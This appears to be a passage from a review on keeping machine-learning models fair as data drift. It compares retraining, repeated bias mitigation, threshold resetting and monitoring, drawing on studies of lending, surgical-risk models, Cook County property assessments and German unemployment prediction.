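Retraining usually aims for a low average error, which can fall even as the gaps between groups grow. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the population, and the current model is wrong about 10% of group A and 15% of group B. An update that cuts the error rate to 8% in group A but raises it to 20% in group B lowers the overall rate from 10.5% to 9.2%. A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will deploy this update, which widens the gap between the groups from 5 percentage points to 12. In *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) argue that updates driven by accuracy therefore cannot ensure fairness, even if the original model was fair. On this view, every update needs its own fairness step.

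In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated loan applicants. At first, the right decision depends only on income, which is unrelated to age, and the model makes no mistakes. Later, older applicants have lower incomes, and age itself also counts against them in the recorded outcomes.

| Model, on the changed data | Accuracy | Older applicants approved | Younger applicants approved |
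|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 36% | 72% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25% | 79% |
| Chosen for equal approval rates | 71.8% | 45% | 44% |

Retraining restored accuracy but widened the gap in approval rates from 36 to 53 percentage points. This supports repeating bias mitigation only for people who want equal approval rates. The retrained model made no mistakes, so it had a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. Anyone who trusts the recorded outcomes and judges fairness by error rates would see no need for further mitigation here.

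### Why an old correction wears out

A developer needs to update the correction from the first release as the data change. In the reweighting example from the introduction, people with the outcome had weights of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B, which gave both groups a 35% outcome rate in training. If the true rate in group B falls from 20% to 10%, the old weights produce training rates of 35% in group A and 19% in group B, so the outcome is again correlated with group membership. New weights of 0.6 and 3, with matching weights for people without the outcome, would bring both groups to 30%.

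Separate thresholds also become outdated. Refitting the model changes its scores, so a threshold chosen for the old version may flag a different share of people under the new one. An old correction can even make matters worse, as it did in the cardiac units that Schrouff and colleagues studied.

### Mitigation during retraining

One way to repeat mitigation is to change the mix of training examples while the model learns. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) does this automatically by adjusting the small batches of records from which a model usually learns. After each pass through the data, it compares how often the model misses people with the outcome in each group. If the model misses a larger share of them in group B, the next batches contain slightly more of these people from group B and slightly fewer from group A. For example, if people with the outcome from each group make up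 10% of a batch and the step size is half a percentage point, group A's share falls to 9.5% and group B's rises to 10.5%. Under certain mathematical conditions, each pass moves the mix one step closer to the best one, until it is within a step of it.

FairBatch suits repeated updates because a developer can apply it by continuing to train an existing model, without working out what kind of drift has happened. However, the developer needs recent records that include both the outcome and the sensitive attribute.

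Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi built the fairness step into FaIRL, the method from the previous section that learns in stages and keeps some old examples. They tested it by having a model predict people's professions from short biographies. The model learned the 28 professions over six stages. The last column shows the typical gap between men and women, measured as the root mean square across professions.

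| Method | Final accuracy | Final gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in stages, no stored examples (LwF) | 17.9% | 4.5 points |
| Learning in stages with stored examples (iCaRL) | 97.7% | 9.5 points |
| The same, with a fairness step (FaIRL) | 94.4% | 4.4 points |
| Training once on all the data, with a fairness step (FaRM) | 99.9% | 0.2 points |

FaIRL more than halved the gap compared with iCaRL but was about 3 points less accurate. LwF had a similarly small gap, but only because its predictions were wrong for most people. FaRM did far better than all three, so an organisation that can keep its records and train from scratch should probably do that.

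FaIRL performed worse with more frequent updates. When each stage added two professions instead of ten, average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 89.5% and the average gap rose from 3.1 to 4.6 points. The test added new professions without changing the old ones, so it shows little about how FaIRL would perform under drift in an outcome it has already learned.

### Correcting after every decision

Iosifidis and colleagues went further with FABBOO, which predicts each person's outcome, receives the true outcome, and adjusts a set of 20 small decision trees before the next person arrives. The trees replace branches that have become less accurate, and training gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rarer.

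FABBOO's fairness step uses running totals since the model's launch. To equalise true-positive rates, it calculates

shortfall = (people with the outcome in group B × true-positive rate in group A) − people among them whom the model flagged

Suppose the model has flagged 80% of the people with the outcome in group A, but only 360 of the 500 in group B. The shortfall is 500 × 0.8 − 360, or 40 people. FABBOO then takes the recent group B members with the outcome whom the model missed, and sets group B's threshold at the 40th-highest score among them. It applies this lower threshold to later members of group B and keeps adjusting it as the totals change.

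Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO on eight real data sets and a synthetic one. When they set it to equalize selection rates, the gap averaged 0.7 percentage points over the whole run. Two earlier fairness methods had average gaps of 6.3 and 19.8 points, and a version of FABBOO that used only data on the latest 1,000 people had a gap of 5.2. When they set FABBOO to equalize true-positive rates, the average gap was 1.0 point. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for people with the outcome and for people without it, was about 71% in both tests, compared with about 70% for a recent method that did not account for fairness.

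The results also show why a small gap alone is weak evidence. On New York police records, one of the earlier fairness methods had a gap in selection rates of less than 0.1 points, but it flagged only 0.4% of the people with the outcome. FABBOO had an equally small gap and flagged 51% of them.

The tests are less informative about drift, because only three of the nine data sets had a meaningful time order and the researchers shuffled the other six. On the real loan data, which were in time order, FABBOO's gap in selection rates was 3.2 points, compared with 5.6 for a similar learner without a fairness step, but its balanced accuracy was about 2 points lower. FABBOO also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next decision, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It adjusts the threshold only for a group named in advance as disadvantaged, so it can't respond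 if drift starts to harm the other group.

Iosifidis and colleagues use running totals because small disadvantages can add up. They cite evidence that the pay gap between Black and White graduates was small at hiring but grew over time. But totals can mislead when group sizes change. Suppose a model's true-positive rate is 60% for both groups in the first year and 90% for both in the second. Group A has 100 people with the outcome in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. The two-year rates are 82.5% for group A and 67.5% for group B. FABBOO would lower group B's threshold even though the rates were equal in both years.

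Making up a genuine shortfall also has a drawback, because the model must temporarily flag a larger share of group B than of group A, and the people who benefit may not be those it missed earlier.

### One cycle with separate thresholds

Staff can also repeat mitigation without retraining, by resetting each group's threshold. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the outcome. In both groups, scores are normally distributed with mean 1 among people with the outcome and mean −1 among everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The model flags anyone who scores above 0.16.

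Then the scores of people in group B who have the outcome fall by 0.4. The table shows the results for group B if the scores of people without the outcome also fall, and if they don't.

| Group B | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | People found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 0.16 | 80% | 12% | 160 | 98 |
| All scores fall, old threshold | 0.16 | 67% | 6% | 134 | 48 |
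| All scores fall, new threshold | −0.24 | 80% | 12% | 160 | 98 |
| Only scores of people with the outcome fall, old threshold | 0.16 | 67% | 12% | 134 | 98 |
| Only scores of people with the outcome fall, new threshold | −0.24 | 80% | 22% | 160 | 179 |

To find the new threshold, staff take recent members of group B who had the outcome and pick the score that 80% of them exceed. If all the group's scores have fallen by 0.4, perhaps because a sensor now reads too low for this group, lowering the threshold by 0.4 fully corrects for the drop.

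In the other case, the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of people in group B apart, and no threshold can fix that. With the new threshold, the model finds 26 more people but raises 81 more false alarms, or about three for each extra person found. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to surgery. Staff should check the false-positive rate before releasing a new threshold. If it has risen sharply, the model probably needs retraining, perhaps with inputs that work better for group B. Retraining will change the scores, so staff will then have to set the thresholds again.

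### When a fair decision changes the next population

A model's decisions can affect the people it is later applied to, an effect left out so far. A loan, for example, can improve or ruin a borrower's credit record, and the next version of the model will learn from the result. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that *long-term fairness* is the usual name for fairness over time rather than in isolated decisions.

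Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied one round of this process. In their lending model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default:

expected change = chance of repayment × gain − chance of default × loss

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects to profit only if that chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 75% chance, 30% have a 60% chance and the remaining 30% have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

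| Share of the group that gets a loan | Repayment chance of the last people included | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +7.0 |
| 40% | 75% | +9.5 |
| 70% | 60% | +6.5 |
| 90% | 40% | −1.5 |

A bank interested only in profit would lend to 20% of the group. If a fairness rule raised that share to 40%, the group would gain more. At 70%, it would gain slightly less than with no rule, and at 90%, it would be worse off than before the lending.

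Liu and colleagues proved, in a model of bank lending, that requiring equal selection rates or equal true-positive rates can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average credit score. Equal selection rates are most dangerous for a small group, because the bank will choose a common rate that suits the larger one. Equal true-positive rates avoid this harm in some cases, but they can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. Pure profit-seeking never lowers the group's average score in this model, provided that the loss from a default, relative to the gain from repayment, is greater for the bank than for the borrower.

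Mitigation is more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, since it would then lend too little without a fairness rule. The model may understate the harm of doing nothing, because it assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate people who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. Liu and colleagues found that their theory held on US credit scores from 2003, but they had to assume how loans would change those scores.

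Repeating the mitigation can compound either effect. If the bank lends to 40% of the group, scores rise, more people qualify without special treatment, and the next correction can be smaller. If it lends to 90%, scores fall, and keeping the rates equal in the next round means lending to people who are even less likely to repay. *Fairness is not static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulates such processes over many rounds, since a fixed data set can't show how people respond to decisions. It revisits three simple models from earlier research, including one of bank lending, and finds that analysing a single step doesn't fully show the long-term consequences. The software used, Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, lets other researchers build similar simulations.

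The effect of a fairness constraint can also depend on people's motivation. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* covers a study in which the same constraint helped in settings where the advantage it gave people outweighed any loss of motivation, but could reinforce the disparity in others.

Supporters of repeated mitigation can reply that the fairness step should target the later effect directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the table, that would mean lending to 40% if the bank could afford it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a training algorithm, ELF, that sets limits on the later effects of a model's predictions. A developer could combine these limits with ordinary fairness criteria, though the paper doesn't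 test the combination. Both approaches need reliable evidence about how decisions affect people, which is harder to get than evidence about whether predictions were right.

### Adaptive teaching and biased records

A feedback loop can also start with a small error in the records. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tutoring program that chooses exercises to match its estimate of each learner's ability. An automated grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from learners who write non-standard English. If the program aims for learners to get half of the exercises right, it will make them easier until these learners actually get 52.6% right (0.5 / 0.95). Exercises that are too easy teach them less, so they fall behind, and the program's low estimate of their ability becomes more accurate.

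In the simulation, 10,000 learners started with the same average ability, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fifth of them were in the affected group. After 100 exercises, average ability was 0.922 among the other learners and 0.884 in the affected group, a gap of 0.038. When the grader wrongly rejected 30% of the affected group's correct answers, the gap was 0.306.

When a learner's estimated ability stays well below that of their cohort for five exercises in a row, the correction gives the learner something slightly harder than the estimate suggests. If the learner passes, the program raises the estimate to that level. This cut the gap from 0.038 to 0.003. It also raised the final ability of the other learners to 0.975, because some had been getting work that was too easy. At the 30% error rate, however, a gap of 0.089 remained because the faulty grader also marked the harder exercises.

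The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in real classrooms is unknown. When Kamalov and colleagues used a neural network to estimate ability, no gap in ability appeared until the error rate reached about 15%, although the network underestimated the affected learners at much lower error rates. The 5% figure comes from a test of three small language models as graders. One rejected 2 of 40 correct answers written in second-language English after accepting the same answers in standard English. The other two rejected none.

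The simulation exposes a weakness in repeated mitigation, which usually assumes that recorded outcomes are correct. In the threshold example, the model finds 134 of the 200 people with the outcome in group B after the drift. If nobody diagnoses half of the 66 people it misses, the records will show only 167 people with the outcome. The true-positive rate will then appear to be 80% instead of 67%, and staff will see no reason to move the threshold. Repeating the fairness step can't solve this problem, so the hospital would have to test some patients the model didn't flag, much as the tutoring program tries out harder exercises.

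### Reacting to noise

A fairness step at every update can respond to chance fluctuations as well as to real drift. Suppose there is no drift, 50 patients in a group have the outcome each month, and staff reset the group's threshold every month so that 80% of the latest 50 score above it. The true-positive rate among future patients will typically be about 6 points above or below 80%, so the mitigation would itself create a gap that changes from month to month.

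Moving the threshold only a quarter of the way each month would cut this variation to about 2 points. After a real change, the threshold would still move about two-thirds of the way in four months. Staff could also repeat mitigation by recalculating the threshold at every update and changing it only if the gap is clearly larger than a tolerated limit.

Experiments with FABBOO show a similar trade-off. In simulated drift, setting the threshold from a short window of 500 people gave smaller gaps than longer windows did, because it discarded outdated records sooner, but the predictions were somewhat less accurate. Iosifidis and colleagues set the tolerated gap at 0.01 percentage points in their main comparisons, so FABBOO would have reacted to almost any fluctuation. A hospital or bank would need to tolerate a much larger gap.

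### Equalising by making one group worse off

A fairness step can also close a gap by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. In the threshold example, suppose that within group B, only the scores of people with the outcome have fallen. Raising group A's threshold from 0.16 to 0.56 would lower its true-positive rate to 67%, the same as group B's.

Software may well equalise true-positive rates by raising group A's threshold, which makes group A worse off. Raising the threshold also cuts group A's false alarms from 98 to 48, so the model makes 278 errors across the two groups. Lowering group B's threshold instead results in 357 errors. A developer who asked for the fewest errors would therefore get the first of these two solutions.

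Something similar happened in the teaching simulation when Kamalov and colleagues tried Thompson sampling, a standard method that experiments more when it is less certain. It halved the gap in ability to 0.019, but the affected group finished at 0.836 and the other learners at 0.856, each lower than with no intervention.

The remedy is to specify what must not get worse. In the example, staff could require a true-positive rate of at least 80% in each group, which rules out raising group A's threshold. Barrainkua and colleagues describe a related approach for areas such as health care, in which developers minimise the worst-served group's error instead of the gap between groups. Neither rule avoids every conflict. If a clinic has a fixed number of appointments, flagging more people in group B will leave fewer for group A.

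### Legal limits on separate thresholds

Separate thresholds for different groups may be unlawful in some settings, and Liu and colleagues note that they could face legal challenges in lending. Barrainkua and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a sensitive attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages one group. A rejected applicant whose score falls between the two thresholds could complain of direct discrimination, since someone from the other group with the same score would have succeeded. But an organisation that keeps a single threshold and doesn't close the gap between groups may face a complaint of indirect discrimination.

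Some mitigation methods avoid separate decision rules for different groups. FairBatch uses the sensitive attribute to choose training examples, but the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone. The correction in the teaching simulation doesn't use group membership, because it compares each learner with the whole cohort. These methods may be easier to defend, though a court could still object to training that treats groups differently.

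Another option is to lower the threshold for everyone. In the example, a shared threshold of −0.24 would restore group B's true-positive rate to 80% and raise group A's to 89%. The gap would shrink only from 13 points to 9, and each group would have 81 more false alarms. An organisation that can't use separate thresholds would have to accept more false alarms, tolerate a larger gap, or retrain the model to work better for group B.

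## Does updating a model restore fairness?

The best evidence on whether updates restore fairness comes from two long studies, one of surgical-risk models for US veterans and one of a system that values homes in and around Chicago. In both, some updates made the results fairer and others did not. Supporters of regular retraining expect an update to narrow the gaps between groups, whereas supporters of repeated mitigation doubt that it will unless it includes a bias-mitigation step.

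### Surgical risk among US veterans

Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They fitted three random forests to the operations from 2013, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on 1,567,321 later operations, up to September 2023, measuring performance every quarter. They kept one copy of each model frozen, while software recalibrated the other copy whenever Adwin detected that calibration for the whole population had worsened. Because the study used past records, the predictions couldn't influence anyone's care.

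The software updated the mortality model twice (in 2014 and 2018), the pneumonia model four times (in 2014 and 2016, and twice in 2020) and the readmission model six times (twice in 2014, once in 2017, once in 2018 and twice in 2020). Every update was a recalibration, so the study doesn't test full retraining.

The table shows the initial gaps, in percentage points, measured on a fifth of the 2013 operations. A positive number means the figure was higher for Black patients than for White patients, or for women than for men.

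| Model | Comparison | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Black − White | 2.0 | 5.4 | −2.0 |
| Readmission | Black − White | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Pneumonia | Black − White | 1.3 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| Mortality | Women − men | 12.5 | 8.6 | −12.5 |
| Readmission | Women − men | 9.6 | −13.8 | −11.4 |
| Pneumonia | Women − men | 9.0 | −17.9 | −9.3 |

Chance could explain all the race gaps in true-positive rates, every race gap in the readmission model, and the mortality model's gap in true-positive rate between men and women. That last gap has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points because few women died.

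Accuracy needs careful reading here, because it combines the two error rates in very unequal proportions:

accuracy = P(Y) × true-positive rate + (1 − P(Y)) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Only 1.1% of patients died, so correctly predicted deaths contribute less than 1 point of the mortality model's 77.6% accuracy. The 12.5-point accuracy gap therefore comes almost entirely from false alarms, which were much more common among men, so restoring accuracy in this study mostly means reducing false alarms.

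### One correction for everyone

Recalibration normally keeps patients in the same order of risk. If the threshold stays fixed, correcting the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold for everyone. The readmission model flagged patients with a predicted risk above 8.8%. Suppose an update cuts everyone's predicted odds of readmission by a fifth. Patients whose old scores were between 8.8% and 10.8% would no longer be flagged. There would be fewer false alarms, but the model would also miss more of the patients who will return to hospital.

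The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, and the frozen model seems to have flagged too many people as a result, since its accuracy fell while its true-positive rate rose. The updates returned accuracy and calibration to their starting levels or better, but pushed the true-positive rate below its starting level. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms would consider the model fixed, but one that uses it to arrange follow-up care might not.

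Applying the same correction to every group changes a gap between them only if the groups have different shares of people near the threshold. If 12% of men without the outcome are no longer flagged, but only 5% of women without it, the gap in false-positive rates narrows by 7 points, even though the update involved no comparison of men with women. The same update could widen the gap in true-positive rates.

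The correction also tends to fit the larger group better. Suppose a model gives 1,000 men and 100 women a risk of 2%, and later 3% of the men and 2% of the women have the outcome. The combined rate is 2.9%, so a single correction raises everyone's score to 2.9%. The men's scores go from 1 percentage point too low to 0.1 points too low, while the women's go from correct to 0.9 points too high. The veterans' data had a similar imbalance, with 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women.

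### The surgical gaps after ten years

Davis and colleagues describe the later gaps mainly as trends. The table shows what happened to each gap in the frozen model and how the updates affected it.

| Gap | Frozen model | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, by sex | Grew | Returned it close to its starting size |
| Mortality: accuracy, by sex | Grew | Slowed the growth |
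| Pneumonia: accuracy, by sex | Grew | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, by race | Grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy, by race | Stable | No effect |
| Pneumonia: calibration, by sex | Shrank | Kept it stable, so it ended wider than in the frozen model |
| Readmission: calibration, by sex | No clear trend | Somewhat wider in later years, perhaps by chance |

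The frozen pneumonia model's calibration gap between the sexes shrank only because its scores became less reliable for men. The updates improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap remained. Davis and colleagues count this as updating making a fairness gap worse. But the updated model worked better for men and no worse for women, so going back to the frozen model would have been levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by making the model worse for men.

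Meanwhile, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew in the same model. According to the paper's discussion, updating eased some of this growth, but the stronger evidence is the paper's own test, which showed no significant difference between the frozen and updated models (p = 0.73 to 0.75).

The pneumonia model is stronger evidence against relying on updates alone. Four updates did not close the accuracy gap that had opened between Black and White patients, though overall calibration alone would have made the updates look successful. In 2023, the calibration gap by race also widened in the pneumonia and readmission models. Neither model had been updated since 2020, and no update followed.

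Both copies of each model scored the same patients, but the comparisons are still imprecise for women. On average, fewer than 90 women a quarter had pneumonia after surgery, so their quarterly true-positive rates are based on very few patients.

### A smaller gap with more errors

In Ceross and Zhu's US employment example, whether updating a model narrowed or widened the gap between groups depended on how the auditor counted people. They compared frozen classifiers with versions updated at fixed intervals, using census survey records from 29 states and ten survey waves. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by an average of 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents.

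The updated models had a higher false-positive rate for Black people than the frozen models, by 0.6 or 1.1 points depending on the weighting. Despite this increase, an auditor who used equal weights and reported only the gap between groups would have reported an improvement.

Changing the statistical method can also produce more definite conclusions without making them more reliable. In 2,000 simulated audits of updated models, a standard way of calculating the margin of error gave 81 definite conclusions, three of them wrong. An alternative method gave 419 on the same data, 43 of them wrong. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced a gap when it hadn't. An organisation should therefore choose its method, and the smallest change that would matter, before it sees the results.

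### One valuation system in three areas

In Cook County, Illinois, updates involve fitting a new model, which the surgical study did not cover. Homeowners there pay property tax in proportion to the county assessor's valuation of their home. Until 2018, the assessor used a separate linear regression for each township and made many undocumented adjustments by hand. The new system uses much more detailed location data and gradient-boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

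The county revalues a third of its territory each year, and each area keeps its values until its next turn. The new system therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared the three areas, using sale prices to measure what homes were worth.

The comparison relies on a *price slope*. For homes sold in the same township and quarter,

log(assessed value / sale price) = constant + slope × log(sale price)

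If the slope is zero, the assessor values cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price. If it is negative, owners of cheap homes pay tax at a higher rate. At Chicago's slope of −0.43 in 2020, a home that sold for half as much as another was assessed 35% higher relative to its price. A slope of zero isn't a realistic target, because sale prices are partly luck. A home that happens to sell for less than it is worth will look over-assessed even if the assessor got its value right, so changes in the slope are more informative than its level.

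### A large gain in Chicago

The 2021 reassessment raised Chicago's slope by an average of 0.216 over two years, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In the example, over-assessment fell from 35% to about 16%. Liu calculates that the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by 19% relative to a $543,000 home. The owner of the cheaper home would save about $660 a year if the whole adjustment were made to that home's assessment.

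To estimate this effect, Liu compared the change in Chicago's slope with changes in the suburbs over the same quarters, before the suburbs had the new system. A causal reading is plausible, though the comparison involves only three areas. The p-value is 0.03 when the analysis adjusts for neighbourhoods' racial composition and 0.08 when it doesn't. A change of leadership alone is an unlikely explanation, because the same assessor's office had revalued the suburbs in 2019 and 2020 with older methods, and the slope there moved by no more than about 0.05. But the county changed the model, the data and the review process together, so the result doesn't isolate the algorithm's contribution.

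The gain seems to come mainly from better prediction. The average error in assessed values fell from 40% to 28% of the sale price. The old regressions had pulled predictions towards the middle of the market, which overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones. In the northern suburbs, where the average error was only 17%, the new system cut it to 16% and had no clear effect on the slope.

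The results for race are less certain. In 2020, among Chicago homes that sold for the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments. The reassessment weakened this link by about a third (p = 0.12). Liu rightly treats this as a move towards neutrality, but owners in those neighbourhoods lost part of a relative advantage, though many of them would also have gained because they owned cheaper homes.

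### Drift that helped the southern suburbs

In the southern suburbs, assessments became fairer before the new system arrived. The slope was −0.46 in 2017, about as bad as Chicago's, and had moved to −0.38 by 2020, while the 2017 values were still in use.

In a hypothetical example, one home is worth $80,000 and assessed at $100,000, or 125% of its price, while another is worth $400,000 and assessed at $380,000, or 95%. Over three years, the cheaper home's price rises by 40% and the other's by 10%. The unchanged assessments are then 89% and 86% of the new prices, so the unfairness has almost disappeared.

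This part of the study has the strongest support. The assessed values were fixed, so only prices and the mix of homes sold could have changed the slope. Repeat sales of the same homes show that prices did rise unevenly. By 2022, homes in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods had reached 2.5 times their 2015 price, compared with 1.4 times in the most expensive fifth.

A reassessment with the older methods in 2020 moved the slope by only another 0.02. The new system produced no gain in 2023, with an estimated effect of 0.007 and a standard error of 0.033. The comparison areas had already adopted the same system by then, which makes them a weaker control. But a simpler check on the 2023 sales also shows no gain, with a slope of −0.39 for the old values and −0.43 for the new ones.

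### Why the same system gained nothing in 2023

Liu begins the explanation by separating differences between neighbourhoods from differences within them. In the southern suburbs, the between-neighbourhood slope rose from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 by the 2023 reassessment, so cheap neighbourhoods were no longer over-assessed relative to expensive ones.

A reassessment discards the old values, so it doesn't build on an improvement that the market has already made. Every reassessment since 2019 has put the between-neighbourhood slope within about 0.1 of zero, wherever it started. Chicago's went from −0.12 to +0.10 in 2021, and the southern suburbs' went from +0.05 to −0.08 in 2023. If the southern slope had still been −0.23, ending at −0.08 would have counted as a gain of 0.15. (Liu puts it at about 0.2.)

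The different starting points explain only about half of the contrast between these two changes. Liu attributes the other half to a turn in the housing market. Prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023, when prices in the most expensive neighbourhoods rose by 6%. A model trained on data from the boom set values near the level each neighbourhood had reached, and these values were too high where prices had grown fastest. A neighbourhood where prices had been rising 10 percentage points a year faster than in another ended up with an assessment about 3.4% higher relative to its sale prices.

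After Chicago's 2021 reassessment, prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising faster than elsewhere in the city. The new values were too low for those neighbourhoods, which helped to flatten the slope, so some of Chicago's gain may have come from good timing. The pattern of errors was measured directly, but Liu offers this explanation as a hypothesis that fits it.

The new system also did not make southern assessments more accurate overall. The average error had already fallen from 36% to 27% in 2020, and it stayed at 27% in 2023. To explore why, Liu trained substitute models on the county's archived data. From 2019 to 2022, the boosted trees did about as well as a simple regression. In 2023, the trees' error was 0.7 points higher when both models estimated values as of 1 January, but the errors did not differ clearly when both predicted prices on the actual sale dates. These results make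 it plausible that a flexible model loses more accuracy when a trend ends, but Liu did not test the county's own models, so the lack of improvement remains unexplained.

### Running the system again

By 2025, Chicago and the northern suburbs had each been reassessed twice under the new system. The table compares the old and new values on the same year's sales. The slopes don't adjust for racial composition, so Chicago's differ slightly from the figures above.

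| Reassessment | Old values when new | Old values three years later | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| South 2020 (older methods) | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Chicago 2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North 2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South 2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago 2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North 2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

In the northern suburbs, the slope worsened while the values were frozen, and the 2025 reassessment fully reversed the decline. Chicago's slope also worsened, but the 2024 reassessment did not correct it. The same office ran the same kind of system both times, so a successful update in one area is weak evidence that an update will work in another.

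In 2021, but not in Chicago's other reassessment, the county added a correction designed to prevent over-assessment of cheaper homes. The software sorted similar homes in each township into fifths by predicted value. It then raised or lowered the predictions in each fifth by their typical percentage gap from recent sale prices, up to a limit of 40%. This was a form of bias mitigation applied to the model's outputs, with price level in place of a sensitive attribute.

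The 2024 values, produced without this step, kept about two-thirds of the improvement in the slope since 2018. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on repeating the step. Skipping it could explain the lost third, but so could changes in the market or chance. The county hasn't published the intermediate predictions needed to determine the cause.

### Yearly retraining in Germany

Schenk and Kern (2024) give a smaller example in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*. They used German labour-market records from 2010 to 2016 to predict whether a newly unemployed person would still be out of work a year later. They fitted a new random forest to each year's records, with the same inputs and settings, and tested it on the following year's data.

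Balanced accuracy stayed fairly steady under the yearly routine, but non-German and German job seekers grew considerably further apart in the share of long-term unemployed people that the models missed. The gap in selection rates also grew, and exceeded the real difference in long-term unemployment between the groups.

As in the earlier prevalence example, a model with the same error rates in both groups would have a gap in selection rates smaller than the real difference in long-term unemployment. The observed gap was larger, so the error rates differed between the groups. A change in who became long-term unemployed therefore does not fully explain the gap.

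Schenk and Kern did not compare their retrained models with a frozen one, so retraining may not have caused the growing gaps, and a frozen model might have done worse. The example does show that fitting a new model every year isn't enough to keep gaps stable. Schenk and Kern recommend monitoring each group even when models are retrained regularly, because a new model can pick up new biases.

### What the cases mean for the four views

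The evidence seems too mixed to say that current data will usually make a model fairer. New models reversed the drift in Cook County's northern suburbs but not in Chicago, and the gaps in Germany grew despite yearly retraining. In the diabetes study by Bilionis and colleagues, the result depended on which past data went into the new model. There is still a good case for updating, because leaving a model alone isn't a safe way to preserve fairness. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew in all three frozen surgical models.

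These failures show that updating alone is unreliable, but they are limited evidence for repeated mitigation because they don't show that a fairness step would have worked. It is also unclear which step would have suited the surgical pneumonia model. Its calibration gap by race was stable for most of the decade while its accuracy gap grew, so recalibrating each race separately would probably have changed little. Separate thresholds or better inputs might have helped more. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare a frozen model, an updated model and an updated model with a fairness step on the same people.

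Monitoring has the strongest support, provided it covers each group separately. The surgical system's alarms led to better overall calibration but left the new race gap in place. In Cook County, sales data could have shown that market changes had already corrected much of the unfairness in the southern suburbs, so the new system had less to improve there.

No study included a model trained to withstand a shift, so the evidence on this approach is indirect. Cook County's drift was partly foreseeable, because with values fixed, anyone could calculate how a given pattern of price growth would change the slope. But a developer in early 2023 would have had to allow for both a continuing boom and a stall in the cheapest neighbourhoods. Values low enough to be fair after a stall would have been too low if the boom had continued, so no single set would have been fair in both cases. The developer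 could have warned the county about this risk by stating a range.

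## How much data it takes to detect a change in a small group

Monitoring and repeated mitigation both depend on measuring the gap between groups before it does much harm. For a small group, collecting enough data to do this can take years, even if every outcome is recorded promptly and correctly.

### Ten informative cases a month

Suppose a hospital's model scores 2,000 patients a month. A group that makes up 5% of them contributes 100 patients, and 10 of those have the outcome. Only these ten count toward the group's true-positive rate. If the rate falls from 80% to 70%, the model will flag about seven of the ten instead of eight. But even at 80%, it would flag seven or fewer in about a third of months.

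If the old rate of 80% is known exactly, the number of cases needed to detect the fall is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 137

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At ten cases a month, collecting enough cases takes 14 months.

| True-positive rate falls from 80% to | Cases needed | Months | Extra patients missed by then |
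|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 53 | 26 |
| 70% | 137 | 14 | 14 |
| 60% | 36 | 4 | 7 |

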